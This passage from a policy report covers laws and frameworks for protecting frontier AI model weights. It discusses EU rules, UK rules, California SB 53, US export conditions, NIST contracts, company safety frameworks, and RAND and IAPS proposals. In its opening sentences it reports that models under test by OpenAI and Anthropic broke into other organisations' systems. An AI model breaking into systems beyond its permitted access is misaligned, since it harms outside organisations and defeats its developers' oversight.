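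OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. During the summer, models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, says that the companies had volunteered documents the Office considered insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents.

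A similar argument could arise over stolen weights. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but nobody outside the developer has used the model in the example facility. Signatories promise to protect a model throughout its life, including development. A developer that hasn't signed and keeps its best model for internal use could more easily argue that the duty to protect it doesn't apply.

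### Data centre laws in the EU and the UK

The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in essential sectors, including providers of data centre services, to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" to manage security risks. A 2024 regulation specifies these measures for data centres and other digital services, covering subjects such as access control, suppliers and physical security. According to its preamble, the requirements are based on standards "such as ISO/IEC 27001". Certification is neither required nor proof of compliance, but a certified operator will already have done much of the work needed to comply.

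NIS2's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The operator in the example is covered because it provides the building to someone else. If the developer bought the building and ran it alone, these rules would no longer apply, even though the weights inside would be just as valuable.

The directive also depends on national laws, and some are late. France's National Assembly approved its version on 17 November 2026, two years after the EU's deadline, and a joint committee of both chambers still has to settle the text, as ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports. The French bill caps fines at 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most important companies.

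Britain is preparing similar rules. The government declared data centres part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Clark (2026), in *Data centres*, notes, and introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. Under the bill, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres above a certain size. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as one megawatt of computing load for a data centre that serves others, and ten megawatts for one that serves only its owner. Suppose that each accelerator in the example facility, with its share of the server, draws one kilowatt:

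40,000 × 1 kilowatt = 40 megawatts

The British rules would cover the site whoever owned it, which would close the gap that NIS2 leaves. Microsoft objects that a cloud company might face the same duties twice, once for its cloud service and again for the buildings that house it.

An operator would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would then have to notify the customers likely to have been affected. These duties would also cover incidents that compromise a system without interrupting the service, which could include a theft of weights. But a thief could copy everything in the example checkpoint store in half an hour, so the developer's lease should require the operator to warn it much sooner.

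The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December. Even after it passes, its duties will begin only when ministers make further regulations, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The government has also proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

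Both regimes exist mainly to protect services that the public depends on. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* mentions lights, safe water and the health service. A training cluster provides no such service while it trains, so a regulator that has to choose may reasonably inspect a site that hosts hospital records instead.

### California's law on unreleased weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions weights explicitly. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenues above 500 million dollars. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

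These words cover sabotage as well as theft, and insiders as well as hackers. However, they require only a description and set no minimum level of protection. The developer must also describe how it takes account of national and international standards, but may decide which ones to follow and how closely.

SB 53 has more force than a simple disclosure rule because the developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, which is about half a day's running cost for the example cluster. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the commitments are enforceable, the developer has a reason to promise little and keep the wording general.

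The reporting rule counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it.

### Security conditions on exported chips

The US government can also attach conditions to the accelerators themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, largely escaped the limits. A facility with 40,000 such chips would have been far above that:

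40,000 ÷ 1,700 = about 24 times the limit

A company that wanted to build on this scale outside the United States and 18 close allies could apply to become a validated end user. To receive larger shipments, it had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. The cybersecurity conditions drew on the "High" level of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which takes its controls from NIST SP 800-53. The rule also put the weights of the most capable unpublished models under export control for the first time.

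This would have been an unusually strong way to enforce a standard, because a company that failed the conditions would have received no chips. The conditions would also have applied before construction, when shielding and thicker walls are cheapest to add. But they would not have covered the example facility if it stood in Texas, so a state that wanted the model could have attacked the American site instead.

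The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have imposed "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and damaged relations with countries outside the favoured group. No general rule replaced it at the time, and officials turned to separate agreements and licences. In November 2025 they approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions.

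Case-by-case licences let officials adapt conditions to each site and buyer. But the public can't compare unpublished conditions with a standard, and a company planning a data centre can't design for conditions it hasn't negotiated yet.

### How NIST texts reach companies through contracts

NIST cannot order a private company to do anything, but federal agencies have to follow its security standards and pass many of them on to suppliers. NIST publishes a document, an agency or the whole government adopts it, and a contract clause then requires the supplier to comply.

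FedRAMP applies NIST's controls to cloud companies that sell to federal agencies. Defence contractors are subject to a contract clause under which they "shall provide adequate security" for systems that hold certain defence information. The clause refers to NIST SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements derived mostly from NIST's main catalogue of controls. Although the NIST text is itself voluntary, a contractor that falsely claims to comply with it may have to pay up to three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

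These contracts protect the government's information, so they are of limited use for protecting model weights. If the example developer sold a chatbot to an agency, FedRAMP would cover the cloud service that answered the agency's questions. It would not normally cover the cluster that trained the model, even though a copy stolen from there would be just as useful to the thief. A new clause could require the seller to protect every copy of any model it supplies. Agencies could add this without waiting for Congress, but a developer that found it too expensive could stop selling to them.

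### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The three companies' own frameworks take quite different approaches to security:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version |
| Attackers covered | Criminals, activists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and states' untargeted attacks | No fixed list; the company assesses the threats itself | Varies with a model's abilities, from RAND's SL2 to SL4 |
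| Attackers excluded | States that single the company out, and sophisticated insiders | None by name | None by name, but no threshold calls for SL5 |
| Who checks | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | An internal safety group, a board committee and outside security auditors | The company's own governance bodies |

Anthropic's promise is the easiest to test because the company lists the threats it excludes. These exclusions apply to its ASL-3 security standard, which it adopted in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a new model might help someone develop biological weapons. The standard is not meant to stop a spy whom a foreign government has placed on the staff, for example. OpenAI's promise is harder to test because the company doesn't specify how strong an attacker its controls should stop. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels but not the specific measures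 that go with them.

OpenAI's commitment is the clearest of the three about who does the checking, because it specifies regular audits by outsiders. Such an audit, like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, can exclude the training cluster, so a customer would need to see its scope.

The companies also draw on different sources. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of sources, including SP 800-53, SOC 2, RAND's work on model weights, ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from the US National Security Agency. Two developers can both claim to follow recognised standards but have few controls in common.

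Anthropic made the largest change in 2026, when it revised its policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against the most capable states is mostly in the second group, because Anthropic doesn't think a single company can achieve it without government help. This is more candid than a promise it couldn't keep, but nobody has now committed to that protection. The other two companies make similar allowances. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations that work fully only if other developers adopt them.

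All three frameworks also gained some legal force in 2026, through SB 53 in January and the AI Office's new powers in August. Before then, a company that breached its own policy mainly risked its reputation.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how the United States enforces security in nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, card payments and government contracting. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity industry. In the cases they studied, the overseers had concluded that the market alone wouldn't produce enough security, so they used rewards and penalties to change companies' incentives.

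They found that a working regime needs four things: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and penalties or the threat of losing a benefit. Where one was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. SB 53 has an enforcer but doesn't set a security level for it to enforce. RAND's SL3 does set one, but nobody is responsible for enforcing it.

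The requirements can take three forms. A prescriptive rule specifies the safeguard, such as encrypting every checkpoint. An outcome-based rule specifies the result, for example that testers must fail to remove a file from the checkpoint store. A risk-informed rule bases the safeguards on a risk assessment, as ISO/IEC 27001 does. RAND's proposed government regime for AI combines all three. This seems right, because prescribed safeguards are easy to inspect and an outcome test can reveal that they don't work together.

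Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to govern the security of frontier developers. The ratings are their own judgements:

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress makes them compulsory for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Only approved developers may sell to agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
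| Industry certification | A consortium certifies its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own measures, with government advice and intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

Under the compulsory option, developers would register their models, and an agency within the Commerce Department would sort them into risk tiers. The agency would approve each developer's security plan, inspect its sites and send government teams to attempt break-ins. It could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues think this option is the most likely to defend against states.

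The card payment rules are the main precedent for industry certification. They work partly because every shop needs the card networks and banks, which can fine a shop or refuse to process its payments. No one has equivalent power over AI developers. Chip makers and cloud companies come closest, but they would be enforcing rules against their best customers.

Compulsory rules can lapse, as the chemical rules did. Congress set them up under a law that needed regular renewal, then let the law expire in July 2023, and inspectors lost their power to enforce the standards. A developer that expected the same to happen to an AI law might delay expensive building work until the next renewal vote.

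Mitch and colleagues don't recommend copying any of these regimes, because each reflects the politics of its time. They also note that AI has little history from which to estimate the harm a security failure could do. How reasonable the compulsory option seems depends on whether one expects frontier AI to become as dangerous as a nuclear accident.

### The proposal for a phased standard

The think tank IAPS drew on input from 21 security experts to argue for a standard written specifically for AI data centres. NIST would draft it with industry and with defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The first phase would collect current best practices, and later phases would add protection against the most capable states.

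The economic argument is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose that losing the weights would cost the developer one billion dollars and everyone else nine billion, and that a safeguard would cut the annual chance of theft by one percentage point:

Value to the developer: 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million dollars a year

Value to everyone: 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million dollars a year

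If the safeguard cost 40 million dollars a year, a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it, even though society would benefit. A rule or a subsidy would change that decision, but better information would not.

Under IAPS's plan, which doesn't rely on a general mandate, governments could write the standard into purchasing contracts and export licences. Companies could also meet the standard to show investors, insurers and customers that their security was good. IAPS also wants AI data centres to report incidents to the US government, either under rules for critical infrastructure or through contracts. Those reports would help with revising the standard by revealing which attacks had succeeded.

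IAPS stresses that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, yet the protections it leaves for later phases are often the ones that affect the building. If the first phase covered only logins, backups and networks, the example operator could finish a data hall with no room for shielding. The first phase should therefore include inexpensive preparations for the later ones. NIST's workshop and draft of July 2026 begin the work IAPS wants, but they contain no requirements that a contract could cite.

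### The case against a mandate, and the replies

Cost is the usual objection to a compulsory standard, and it falls unevenly. Suppose that compliance costs 50 million dollars a year. The example cluster costs 1.92 million a day to run:

50,000,000 ÷ (1,920,000 × 365) = 7 per cent

Costs would double for a start-up that spent 50 million dollars a year on computing. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, since few can afford to train such models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's security chapter assumed it would cover only about five to 15 companies.

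A harder objection to a mandate is that security can slow research, and competitors in China may not face equally strict rules. Supporters answer that a competitor who steals the weights gains more than one who works faster, and that a common rule stops American companies from weakening security to get ahead of one another. These arguments are convincing for safeguards that clearly make theft harder, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, but much less so for paperwork or for restrictions whose effect on research nobody has measured, including much of the SL5 draft.

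Rules also become outdated. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations once covered only a handful of models, but the experts behind the security chapter warned that hundreds could exceed it within a few years. They asked for a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI changes a lot in two years, so it is better to put the goal in the law and leave the technical details to a document that a standards body can revise quickly. This still depends on the standards body keeping up, and NIST has already missed its own dates for the AI overlays.

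A regulator also needs people who can recognise poor security. The same experts wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and thought EU recruitment rules made it hard to hire the best specialists. AI companies can pay them far more. RAND's proposal to use government break-in teams would help because the teams already exist, but they also have other systems to test.

The most serious objection is that companies may comply without becoming secure. The American retailer Target passed its card security assessment in September 2013. Within months, criminals had stolen about 40 million customers' card details. IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, which have had compulsory standards for decades.

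These failures are a reason to test whether security works, as well as checking documents. A regulator could order the kind of test theft suggested earlier for SL3. If the testers succeeded, the developer would have to fix the weakness and face another attempt, regardless of its certificates. Such a test would be harder to pass with paperwork, and it could get more difficult as attackers improved. It would also let companies choose their own safeguards, partly answering the complaint about rigid rules.
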